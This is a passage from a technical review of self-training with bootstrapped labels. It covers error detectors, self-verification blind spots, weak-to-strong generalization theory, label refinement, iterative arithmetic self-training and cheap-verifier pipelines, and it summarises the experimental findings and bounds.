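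That share determines how well a detector works overall. If a fraction $s$ of the errors are self-consistent and both kinds face the same correct answers, then

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-s)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{inconsistent}}+s\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{self-consistent}}.$$

Semantic entropy's scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ give an overall score of 0.80 when a fifth of the errors are self-consistent, 0.67 when half are, and 0.55 when four fifths are. The detector's overall score would fall as the model improved, even though its score on each kind of error stayed the same.

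Answer probability no longer helps separate right answers from wrong ones because a model that gives the same answer 16 times in a row has put most of its probability on that answer, whether or not it is correct. With P(True), the model grades its own answer, so the misconception that produced a wrong answer can also lead the model to judge it correct. P(True) still scored as high as 0.75 on self-consistent errors, so a model sometimes judges an answer using information it didn't use to produce it.

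Weighting votes by confidence did not help in Althoubi's experiments either. He tested various confidence signals in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and no weighted vote was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When he fitted a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, a higher answer probability counted in an answer's favour without reasoning but against it with reasoning on.

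### Asking the model to check its own answer

P(True) is a one-word verdict. A fuller check lets the model look at the problem again in a new conversation and explain its judgement. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this on questions about medical images, using five datasets and six open models that take both images and text. On average the checkers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, a share called the blind-spot rate.

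Lenient checkers could explain part of this, so Jin and colleagues had every model judge every other model's wrong answers without naming the source. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how plausible each model's errors were, all six checkers favoured their own errors. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it. The checkers also favoured their own correct answers, but the preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones.

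Even when a model could not see the proposed answer and had to answer the question from scratch, 79% of its new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it. Under stricter regrading of the same experiment, only about 8% of the wrong answers became correct. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Jin and colleagues did not draw repeated samples to classify the errors, but most of these errors clearly recur.

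The models then revised their answers over five turns. In each turn, the model checked its current answer and used its verdict and explanation to write the next answer. By the fifth turn, the models had accepted 87.7% of the initially wrong answers at least once while they were still wrong. In a separate run on two of the datasets, this figure ranged from 75.9% to 98.5% depending on the model.

"At least once" is a lenient criterion. A checker that accepted only 20% of wrong answers on each turn, independently, would accept 67% of them at least once in five turns. The final outcomes are stronger evidence. Depending on the dataset, the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, while 67% to 96% ended both wrong and accepted. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the models also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

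These models are small and poorly suited to the task. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, five of them accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The 71% is therefore not a reliable estimate for stronger models or for text.

Jin and colleagues designed a better check that needs no second model. They had the model produce a rival answer, identify a visible detail that would distinguish the two, and look for that detail with both answers hidden. The model then matched its observation to one of the answers without knowing which it had originally proposed. On one dataset, this cut the share of wrong answers the model accepted from 72% to 40%, but raised the share of correct answers it rejected from 15% to 31%. In the five-turn loop, accuracy stayed at its starting level instead of falling. The image probably matters here because it gives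 the model something specific to look at again, which a trivia question answered from memory does not.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across different but related prompts. In its medical case study, higher consistency was associated with greater vulnerability to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This association doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more vulnerable.

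### Do internal states reveal more than the answers?

The probe was the best detector in Tan and colleagues' comparison, far better than semantic entropy. Its score of 0.79 means that it still rated a self-consistent error as more likely to be correct than a correct answer about one time in five. The probe's performance does not necessarily mean that the model "knows" its answer is wrong.

The probe had help, however. It learned from answers that an outside source had marked right or wrong, which is exactly the information that bootstrapped labels lack. If gold labels exist only for a different kind of question, the probe trained on the other dataset is the fairer comparison, and it scored 0.73. (Adding a probe of a second model raised these scores.)

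Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling a learned link. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong link between the two names. The same link helps it answer other questions about Obama correctly. A probe that mainly detects such recall would treat the false answer much like a true one.

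Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject of a prompt to the later words and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. For Llama-3-8B, a probe of the final word's activations scored 0.93 at detecting unassociated errors but only 0.69 at detecting associated ones. Answer probability scored 0.86 and 0.49, respectively.

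Associated errors made up about 16% of all errors. They accounted for 14% of answers about the most popular group of subjects, but only 1% for the least popular. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions that it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new ones, but after training on associated errors, it declined only 33%. Their categories depend on how the model arrived at an answer, not on whether it repeats the answer, so associated errors probably overlap with self-consistent errors, but the extent is unmeasured.

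Another approach is to look for the right answer inside the model when it gives a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models of up to 8 billion parameters factual questions and tried to read the start of the correct answer from their intermediate layers. They counted a success when the correct answer's first word-piece scored higher than those of up to eight plausible alternatives. This happened in 23% to 43% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly, depending on the model and the reading method.

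The trained reading method alone found the answer in 27% to 31% of cases, compared with 10% to 15% for a control trained on random labels. Some failures therefore contain a real signal, but the three methods often disagreed about which ones. All three found the answer in only 10% to 16% of cases. Ruscio and Thompson warn against assuming that a model believes an answer because it can be read from the model.

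Strengthening the correct answer's signal in the final layer made the model start with the right word-piece in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was then correct only 31% to 38% of the time. The edit also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used to find which bootstrapped labels to discard.

Changing the prompt sometimes brought out the right answer without any editing. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one format or instruction produced the correct answer to a question and another did not. Comparing answers across prompts would flag such a case even if the model always gave the same wrong answer to one of the prompts.

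## When can retraining correct wrong labels?

A wrong label does lasting damage only if the retrained model learns to repeat it. Models trained on another model's labels often end up more accurate than the labels, so training must remove some of the errors. Which ones it removes depends largely on how easily the new model can learn the pattern behind them.

Much of the evidence comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model (the teacher) labels the data and a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels. Because the labels come from a different model, they are not strictly bootstrapped, but using two models lets experimenters change the teacher's errors without changing the student.

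### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They measured the result as performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on gold labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model.

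In an appendix, Burns and colleagues held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed only the pattern of the errors. They ran SciQ science questions through a mid-sized model and stored its internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers. The teachers and the student were all linear classifiers. Each teacher could use only the first $k$ numbers on the list, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any teacher exactly. The teachers trained on 10,000 gold-labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

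After training on a teacher's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the teacher. It also agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. A perfect student would agree only when the teacher was right, so this student had learned some of the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then flipped some gold labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the teacher's. The student's accuracy rose well above the labels' accuracy, because the flips had no pattern to learn.

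Finally, they added random flips to the labels of the teacher with 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, and improved no further.

The student removed the random errors in this mixture but kept the systematic ones, as a majority vote does, and this is the central problem with bootstrapped labels. Anyone who compared the student only with its noisy labels would see a success. If random flips had lowered the accuracy of a teacher's labels from 75% to 65%, a student that scored 75% would seem to have corrected many of the errors, although it had corrected none of the teacher's own.

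In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues also added random noise to a weak model's labels, hoping to make the errors harder to learn. The students reproduced the labels less well early in training but ended up no more accurate.

On other language tasks, they started from gold labels and flipped as many as a weak model would have got wrong. They flipped labels for the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples on which the gold-trained student was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. The results varied widely even though all the label sets were equally accurate.

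Flipping the labels on the longest prompts creates a simple rule, which the student learned much faster than a real model's errors. With random flips, accuracy often improved throughout training. With a weak model's labels, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the weak model's mistakes. A deliberately adversarial test flips the labels on the examples that the student would most confidently get right.

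In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the weak label trivial to copy by adding to every prompt a sentence in which the user gave the label as their own opinion and asked what the model thought. With ordinary training, PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With a confidence loss, an extra training term that encourages the student to make confident predictions, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The 0.046 is an average of widely varying results, and the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. The students may have learned to copy the label or may have deferred to the user's opinion, but in either case they largely stopped correcting the teacher.

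Burns and colleagues worried about this case because future models may be very good at imitating human errors. Self-training is already close to this case because a model that trains on its own labels starts out giving those same answers.

Later work has found that real errors can do more or less harm than random ones, depending on the dataset. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares labels from BiomedCLIP, a medical image model, with gold labels flipped at random to the same error rate. On two benchmarks, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUROC 0.08 to 0.20 lower than students trained on the randomly flipped labels. On a set of chest X-rays, their AUROC was 0.027 to 0.044 higher.

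*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a clearer exception for models that learn to rate answers. A systematic shift in the training ratings barely affected performance on clean data, presumably because adding the same amount to every rating leaves their order intact. Random noise steadily reduced performance. A systematic error can therefore do little harm if it doesn't change how the answers rank.

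### How neighbours correct a label

Many theories of retraining rest on the idea that a student treats similar inputs alike. Suppose there are 10,000 yes/no questions in 100 clusters of 100, and that all questions in a cluster have the same right answer. The student cannot tell the questions in a cluster apart, so it gives them all whichever label is most common there. Exactly 2,000 of the labels are wrong, but they can fall in different places:

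| Where the 2,000 wrong labels fall | Labels wrong | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random over all clusters | 20% | 0% |
| 10 clusters wholly wrong, the rest scattered | 20% | 10% |
| 20 clusters wholly wrong | 20% | 20% |
| 25 clusters with 80 wrong labels each | 20% | 25% |

Retraining can correct scattered errors because the correct labels around them outnumber them. A typical cluster has about 20 wrong labels and 80 correct ones, and the chance that wrong labels make up half of any cluster is less than one in a million. Retraining can't correct a wholly mislabelled cluster, because it has no correct labels. In the last row, retraining adds errors because the wrong majority in each of the 25 clusters also overrides the 20 correct labels.

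Retraining may correct an isolated error about Australia's capital, because correct labels on similar questions can outnumber it. The payroll clerk's overtime rule mislabels a whole cluster, leaving no correct labels among similar inputs. However, similarity depends on the student model, and one that groups inputs more broadly might connect a mislabelled cluster to correct examples elsewhere.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a guarantee. They call two inputs neighbours if small permitted changes, such as slightly altering an image, could make them coincide. For a set of inputs $V$, let $\mathcal N(V)$ be the set of all neighbours of its members, including the members themselves, and let $P_i(V)$ be the share of class $i$ that lies in $V$. The class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if

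$$P_i(\mathcal N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}\quad\text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a.$$

Every small enough group of inputs has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times the group's size, unless the neighbourhood covers the whole class.

The argument is a count of disagreements. Suppose that neighbours always belong to the same class and that the student always gives them the same answer. Let $e$ be the share of inputs with wrong labels, and let $v$ be the share on which both the label and the student are wrong. The neighbourhood of those shared mistakes covers at least $cv$, and the student is wrong on all of it. At most $e$ of that neighbourhood has wrong labels, so the student contradicts at least $cv-e$ correct labels. It also contradicts the $e-v$ wrong labels that it corrects. Altogether it disagrees with the labels on at least

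$$(cv-e)+(e-v)=(c-1)v.$$

The true answers disagree with the labels on only $e$. A student that fits the labels at least as well as the truth does must therefore have $v\le e/(c-1)$. It also cannot contradict more correct labels than the number of wrong ones it keeps, or it would again fit worse than the truth. Its total error is thus at most $2v$, which gives

$$\text{student's error}\le\frac{2e}{c-1}.$$

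Wei and colleagues prove this with an extra term, $2c\mu/(c-1)$, where $\mu$ bounds the share of inputs that lie too close to another class. They require fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong and an expansion factor $c$ above 3. They also cap $c$ at one divided by the highest error rate in any class. If 10% of the labels are wrong in every class, $c$ is 5 and the classes are well separated, the student's error is at most 5%. At $c=3$, the bound equals the labels' error rate, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

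A wholly mislabelled cluster has no neighbours outside itself, so its neighbourhood is no larger than the cluster. The expansion factor is then 1 and the guarantee fails.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a version that depends on what the student can learn. Take the labelled inputs of one class and split them into $G$, those with correct labels, and $B$, those with wrong ones. Let $\alpha$ be the share in $B$, which must be below one half. Now let $U$ be any part of $G$ that some possible student would answer correctly and consistently across neighbours. The condition is that whenever $U$ makes up more than a set share $q$ of $G$,

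$$P(\mathcal N(U)\mid B)>c\,P(U\mid G).$$

So if a student gets a large part of the correctly labelled inputs right, many of the mislabelled inputs must be their neighbours. Write $y$ for the true answer, $\tilde y$ for the label, and $\rho$ for the share of inputs where the student $f$ gives some neighbour a different answer. If $q$ is small enough and the student fits the labels reasonably well, then

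$$\text{err}(f,y)\le\text{err}(f,\tilde y)+\alpha\Big(1-\tfrac32c\Big)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho.$$

Without any condition on neighbours, the best available bound on the student's error is its disagreement with the labels plus $\alpha$. Expansion lowers this bound by $\tfrac32c\alpha$. For example, if 20% of the labels are wrong, $c$ is 0.8, and the student disagrees with 15% of the labels and always gives neighbours the same label, its error is at most $0.15+0.2\times(1-1.2)=11\%$.

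Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a very crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and left all other reviews unlabelled. A student that saw only word counts could give all its weight to those two words and match every label without correcting any. Their student instead used a neural network's representation of the whole text, which made the teacher's rule hard to copy exactly. They computed the predicted limit from a tighter version of the theorem, and the student's figures are the worst of five runs:

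| Reviews that are truly | Labels wrong | Measured expansion | Student disagrees with labels | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

As the theory predicted, retraining corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but did not reduce the number of errors on positive ones. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. This is encouraging for filters that discard doubtful labels, because a student can fill the gaps from neighbouring examples if most of those are labelled correctly.

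*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the same measure to finding cell nuclei in brain images. The predicted limit on the student's error was 0.32. The student's actual error was 0.17, which was lower than the labels' error.

### What the student can represent

For linear students, there is an exact account of which errors survive. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by minimising squared error. Let $f$ be the true answers, and let the labels be $g=f+e$. Split any function into a part $P$ that the student can represent and a part $Q$ that it cannot. With unlimited data, a student trained on $g$ learns $Pg$, and the two errors are

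$$\text{labels: }\|Pe\|^2+\|Qe\|^2,\qquad\text{student: }\|Pe\|^2+\|Qf\|^2.$$

The student reproduces $Pe$, the part of the error that it can represent, and drops the rest, $Qe$. It also misses $Qf$, the part of the truth that it couldn't have learned even from gold labels. Retraining helps only if $\|Qe\|^2$ is larger than $\|Qf\|^2$.

The accuracy of the labels alone does not determine whether retraining can correct the wrong ones. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

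If the student can represent the labels exactly, then $Pg=g$ and the student matches the teacher exactly. This is an idealised version of the case in which Burns and colleagues' student learned its teacher's mistakes. The same result applies to a linear model that retrains on its own predictions, so retraining leaves the model unchanged.

Self-training can therefore correct errors only if something differs between the two rounds of training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier theories in which the student has greater capacity, has stronger or different regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions), or stops training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper examines whether a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher can still do better when trained to convergence. This depends on whether a subspace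 retains more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise.

Retraining can remove some systematic errors. An error caused by the teacher's own limits or settings may disappear in a student that doesn't share them. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses regression models built on randomly chosen features. In some settings, the student improves with more data at the best possible rate, even though the teacher's own error does not shrink at all as its data grows. The student can improve whether bias or variance dominates the error.

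Whether retraining corrects wrong labels also depends on how long it runs. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small image network, the student, that learns from an even simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrects labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models. Stopping early could preserve the correction, but a student's growing agreement with its labels doesn't show when to stop, because agreement grows whether the student is learning from the correct labels or the wrong ones.

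### Can the student write better labels first?

The stronger model can use the weak labels as hints to write its own labels, then train on those instead. This method, called label refinement, produces bootstrapped labels in the strict sense.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, proved that under their assumptions, retraining a strong model with weak labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove. They treat a model's responses as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas. Given a prompt $x$, the untuned strong model picks concept $k$ with probability $p(k\mid x)$ and responds according to it. The ideal model would respond the same way within each concept but pick concepts with different probabilities, $q(k\mid x)$. The weak labels only indicate which concept is wanted.

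With refinement, the strong model has to infer the concept from those labels. Let $C(k\mid x,k')$ be the probability that it settles on $k$ when the right concept is $k'$. The refined labels then follow concept $k$ with probability

$$\hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,C(k\mid x,k').$$

Unless these probabilities match $q(k\mid x)$, the refined labels are biased. Suppose the right persona is always polite, but the model infers from the hints a rude one 10% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels will be rude, however many the model writes. For one form of refinement, Somerstep and colleagues show that the bias shrinks exponentially as the concepts become easier to tell apart in the weak labels, so it can be small. In their framework, training directly on the weak labels also leaves a permanent error, because the model learns the weak model's flaws within each concept along with the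 right choice of concept.

They give a procedure that finds the right answer in the limit. It separates the concepts in both models' outputs, matches them between the models, and takes the proportions from the weak model and the responses from the strong one. They describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

A small experiment fitted the theory. It used labels from several weaker models to teach a persona to GPT-4o-mini, the strong model. Training directly on those labels reduced its accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. A simple version of the ideal procedure grouped the strong model's own outputs and trained it on the group closest to the weak labels. This preserved accuracy and transferred the persona.

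That solution relies on the strong model having a good set of responses to choose from. A misconception that appears under every persona would remain, because changing the proportions of the concepts cannot produce an answer that none of them contains.

### Can one tell in advance?

Sometimes the make-up of the data gives a warning. A classifier trained on photographs in which cows usually stand in pastures may learn to recognise pastures. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how such shortcuts pass from teacher to student. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of untypical examples (cows elsewhere, say) in the teacher's gold-labelled data, $\eta_u$ the share in the data that it labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ the share in the test. When the two models represent backgrounds very differently and the student has plenty of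 data, the error due to the shortcut is proportional to

$$(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\ \text{for the teacher},\qquad(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\ \text{for the student}.$$

The student's shortcut error disappears if its training set has the same share of untypical examples as the teacher's. If that share is 40% in the teacher's data, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test data, the student's shortcut error is 0.09, nine times the teacher's 0.01. The student may still do better overall because it also removes some ordinary noise, but no amount of extra data guarantees this.

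Tests on four image datasets showed the same pattern. When the teacher had been trained on skewed data, students improved with equally skewed unlabelled data, but surprisingly improved less as that data became more balanced. Balanced data contains more examples where the shortcut fails, so the teacher is likely to mislabel more of it.

Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that puts less weight on labels the student finds implausible. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher was skewed, the selection tended to remove untypical examples, and it mattered more than the change of loss. (Burns and colleagues had tried the same kind of loss without any such selection and found no benefit.)

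A confidence filter can remove systematic errors if the student is unsure where the teacher is wrong. It is much less useful when a model filters its own self-consistent errors, since the model is usually confident in those. *Trust Functions* (2026) also treats the task as learning which weak labels to trust, and warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the data shifts. *DC-W2S* (2026) uses consensus to choose labels for a model that grades steps of reasoning in biology. However, if a whole cluster is mislabelled in the same way, agreement between neighbouring labels cannot reveal the error.

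Expansion is harder to check than the mix of the data. Wei and colleagues tested their condition on images from an artificial generator, because the condition concerns all possible inputs and the examples in a real training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Lang and colleagues could estimate theirs from a finite sample, but they needed true labels to know which labels were wrong. Finding the set of inputs that expands least is also computationally intractable, so they searched among the sets that different training runs produced. This search can miss the set that expands least, which may be the mislabelled cluster that matters most.

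Li and Cai show that the two-worlds argument also applies to retraining. In their example, the two worlds cannot be told apart from unlabelled data, but training on the same teacher's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one and increases it by 1 in the other.

How often a student disagrees with its training labels limits how much it can have corrected, and measuring this requires no gold labels. If a student disagrees with 2% of its labels, its accuracy on the labeled examples can differ from the labels' accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so it has corrected very little. Greater disagreement makes more correction possible but doesn't show that any has happened. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, the student disagreed with far more of the labels on positive reviews than on negative ones, yet accuracy improved only on the negative ones.

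*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out the same difficulty in earlier theory, which bounds the student's error by

$$\text{teacher's error}-(\text{misfit}-\epsilon).$$

The misfit is the measurable difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. But the theory leaves the remainder $\epsilon$ largely unspecified, and without knowing $\epsilon$ we cannot tell whether the student has improved.

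In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 gold labels were enough to tell whether training on a teacher's labels would beat using the labels directly, with a 10% chance of error. That number stayed flat when they added duplicates of the same teacher, but it rose with independent teachers, from 175 labels for two teachers to 749 for 256. These figures come from linear models and artificial data, so they show that the number of gold labels needed can be manageable, but not how many a language model would need.

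With yes/no labels, you can test whether a trained student is more accurate than its labels by checking only the examples on which they disagree, since exactly one of them is right each time. A student no better than its labels would be right on at least 35 of 50 such examples only about 0.3% of the time, so a result that good is unlikely to be luck. But this test can't find a mislabelled cluster that the student has learned, because the student and the labels agree there. Finding those errors requires gold labels on examples where the two agree.

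## What happens when a model labels ever harder problems?

Retraining on one batch of bootstrapped labels can correct some of them, but many self-training schemes run for dozens of rounds. People often have gold labels for easy problems but none for hard ones. A model can then label slightly harder problems, train on those labels, and repeat at the next level of difficulty, as in the multiplication experiment. Any mistake it learns at one level can affect its labels at every later level.

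### How small mistakes grow

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) used the term "error avalanching" for what happens when a model makes a small mistake, trains on it, and then makes more or larger mistakes in its next batch of labels. At the time, language models that trained on their own output usually stopped improving after a few rounds.

The researchers gave a language model with 582 million parameters gold labels for sums of up to six digits and taught it two ways to add. It could write the whole answer at once, or it could use a slower method: add the last digits, write down the result and restate the rest as a shorter sum. The slow method worked almost perfectly on sums one digit longer than any in the training data, while the fast method did not. The model could therefore label longer sums with the slow method, then learn from those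 labels to add them with the fast one.

Two checks removed doubtful labels. In the first, the model shortened a sum one digit at a time, up to five times, and guessed the rest after each step. The most frequent guess became the label. In the second, the model solved $a+b$ and $b+a$ separately, and the program discarded both if the answers differed. Each check lowered the error rate of the new labels. The model progressed through 22 levels, from 7 digits to 28, before accumulated errors stopped the training at 29. Tested without step-by-step working, it correctly answered at least 98% of sums at every length up to 29 digits, but only 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and none at 35.

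The vote and the swap check can both miss a shared error. If the model gets the last digit wrong the first time it shortens a sum, all five guesses will contain that wrong digit. Swapping the two numbers helps only if the mistake depends on their order, and a model that always took 7 + 8 to be 16 would be wrong in either order. For the larger of the two models that Zhang and Parkes tested, repeated shortening with only the swap check sometimes gave better labels than the vote and swap check together. They speculate that the errors were less correlated without the vote.

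### Longer sums and products

Lee and colleagues got further with much smaller models of 14 million parameters. For ordinary addition, they started with two million gold-labelled sums of up to 10 digits. In each round, the model labelled 50,000 new sums that were one digit longer, then trained on all the data so far, with half of the training sample drawn from the newest batch. Without a filter, accuracy collapsed within a few rounds. When they dropped answers more than two digits shorter than the longest in the batch, the model stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits.

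Multiplication needed smaller steps. The model produced poor labels when it went straight from five-by-five-digit problems to six-by-six, so the training schedule lengthened one number to six digits while the other started again at one digit and grew. This schedule took 41 rounds to reach ten-by-ten. A faster one took 19, but it added new problem sizes only once the model scored over 99% on them, and measuring that accuracy requires gold labels.

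The five-model vote described earlier raised label accuracy on five-by-six problems from 31% to 93.3%. This comparison used models that had just finished their gold-label training, whereas in the loop the models reached those problems only after several rounds on easier ones. The vote must also have discarded most of the problems. A problem gets a correct label only if at least four of the five models solve it, and the models averaged 31% accuracy, so at most $0.31/0.8$, or 39%, of the problems can get a correct label. Since 93.3% of the labels that passed were correct, the vote kept at most about 42% of the problems.

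The vote worked better when the five models stayed independent. When Lee and colleagues trained all five on the same bootstrapped labels, the models did worse on longer problems than when each trained on its own, presumably because sharing labels led them to make the same mistakes. Dropping the vote and training on five times as many unfiltered labels gave worse results than training on fewer.

Wrong labels that got through persisted. Lee and colleagues collected the 19-digit sums that a model had labelled wrongly and tested it on them again in later rounds. Its accuracy on those sums fell, so training had reinforced the mistakes. The model still learned longer sums, apparently treating the wrong labels as exceptions. When the researchers added errors on purpose, performance held steady until the errors reached a certain level, then crashed. Models tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than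 after 5.

Random errors did damage only when they were very common. Models still performed well when random numbers of the right length replaced 80% of the labels for 19-digit sums. A minority of correct labels can still teach the right rule in this case because the random numbers don't support any particular alternative. The one-half limit on random flips applies to yes/no labels, where every wrong label supports the same alternative.

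An average can also hide errors on rare problems. Random sums almost never need a carry that runs through every digit. When Lee and colleagues built such sums deliberately, a model that had trained itself on sums of up to 19 digits got only 80% of them right at 20 digits. (With the digits written in reverse, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.)

### A filter for a known mistake

The length filter runs without gold labels, but Lee and colleagues knew what the errors looked like when they designed it. They had compared wrong answers with correct ones and found that most of the wrong ones were too short, and they knew that longer problems should have longer answers. Because the filter uses this knowledge from outside the model, it removes a systematic error that voting might keep.

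That knowledge covers only one kind of mistake. An answer with one wrong digit has the right length and passes. If every answer in a batch is missing the same step, even the longest is too short, so they all pass. The equivalent filter for the payroll clerk who pays double for overtime would flag any payslip with a double rate, but nobody would write it without already suspecting the rate.

A model can also build a label for a hard problem from its answers to easier parts. According to *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), such labels are more accurate than direct answers whenever the errors in the parts and in joining them add up to less than the model's error when it answers directly. The method extended the range of problems that models could solve in three tasks, including addition and grid navigation. But the joining rule can be wrong. For example, a rule that joins the two halves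 of a long sum but loses the carry between them gives wrong labels even if both halves are right. Similar faulty rules undermined the training, although filtering restored the gains on the addition task.

Voting worked best on mazes. Lee and colleagues trained models to find paths of up to 9 steps and then had them label longer ones. Training on unfiltered labels collapsed, but when three models had to agree on each label, the models learned to find paths of up to 30 steps. Voting did about as well as a program that checked whether each move was legal and the path ended in the right place. The models' errors must therefore have differed enough for voting to catch nearly all of them.

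### What gets past a checker

The filter can also be a second model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a system in which a cheap model, the student, answers every question and a checker accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger model, the teacher, replaces the rejected answers, and the student can train on the replacements.

Let $e$ be the student's error rate and $b$ the checker's blind-spot rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the checker accepts every correct answer, it accepts a fraction $eb$ of all answers wrongly and $1-e$ rightly. The wrong share among accepted answers is then

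$$\frac{eb}{eb+(1-e)}=\frac{eb}{1-e(1-b)}.$$

Suppose the student gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker accepts a quarter of the wrong answers and all of the correct ones. Then 50 of the 850 accepted answers, or 5.9%, are wrong. The checker has cut the error rate by more than two thirds, but it has already accepted every error that remains. If its verdicts are consistent, running it again will find none of them.

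To measure real blind spots, Rajput and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers and hid those answers from the checker. On grade-school problems, with gpt-4o-mini as the checker, the blind-spot rate was 12% for the smallest Qwen2.5 student (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% for the one with 14 billion. The differences among the three largest students were within the margin of error. The rate probably rises because better students make subtler mistakes.

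A larger blind spot can cancel the benefit of a better student. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak student is wrong 60% of the time and a strong one 25%. With the measured blind-spot rates of 12% for the weak student and 55% for the strong one, the formula gives 15% wrong among accepted answers for both, although the strong student supplies many more usable labels.

A stronger checker helped a great deal. On harder mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter student, the blind-spot rate fell from 42% with gpt-4o-mini to 5% with gpt-4.1. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. These figures imply that it rejected about 15% of the correct answers, so the formula's assumption fails. If a checker rejects a fraction $f$ of correct answers, the wrong share among those it accepts becomes

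$$\frac{eb}{eb+(1-e)(1-f)},$$

which is about 4% here. For someone collecting training data, this is a good trade if questions are plentiful. For a company trying to save money on a strong model, it is a poor one.

Rajput and colleagues also ran the training loop. Training on the teacher's corrections unexpectedly made the students worse, whichever teacher they tried, and repeated rounds eventually broke the students' output format. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the true error rate of the answers that users would receive ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds. The checker's estimate stayed near 3%, so anyone relying on it would have missed the decline. This was a single training run with models that are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them.

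Rajput and colleagues' theory predicts that, in a loop that does improve the student, training removes the errors that the checker catches and has no direct effect on those it misses. The error rate therefore levels off near $eb$ instead of falling to zero, though fixing the caught errors may also fix some of the missed ones. They tested this in an artificial classification task with a checker that approved any answer to inputs in a fixed region. The error rate fell from 33% to 25% over eight rounds and stopped there. When the student also trained on its own accepted answers, the rate ended at 30%. With a perfect checker, it fell to zero. They acknowledge that the setup almost guarantees such a floor, so the useful finding is how many of the missed errors disappeared anyway. Their experiments have not yet shown the floor in a real language model.

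### Twenty steps up the ladder

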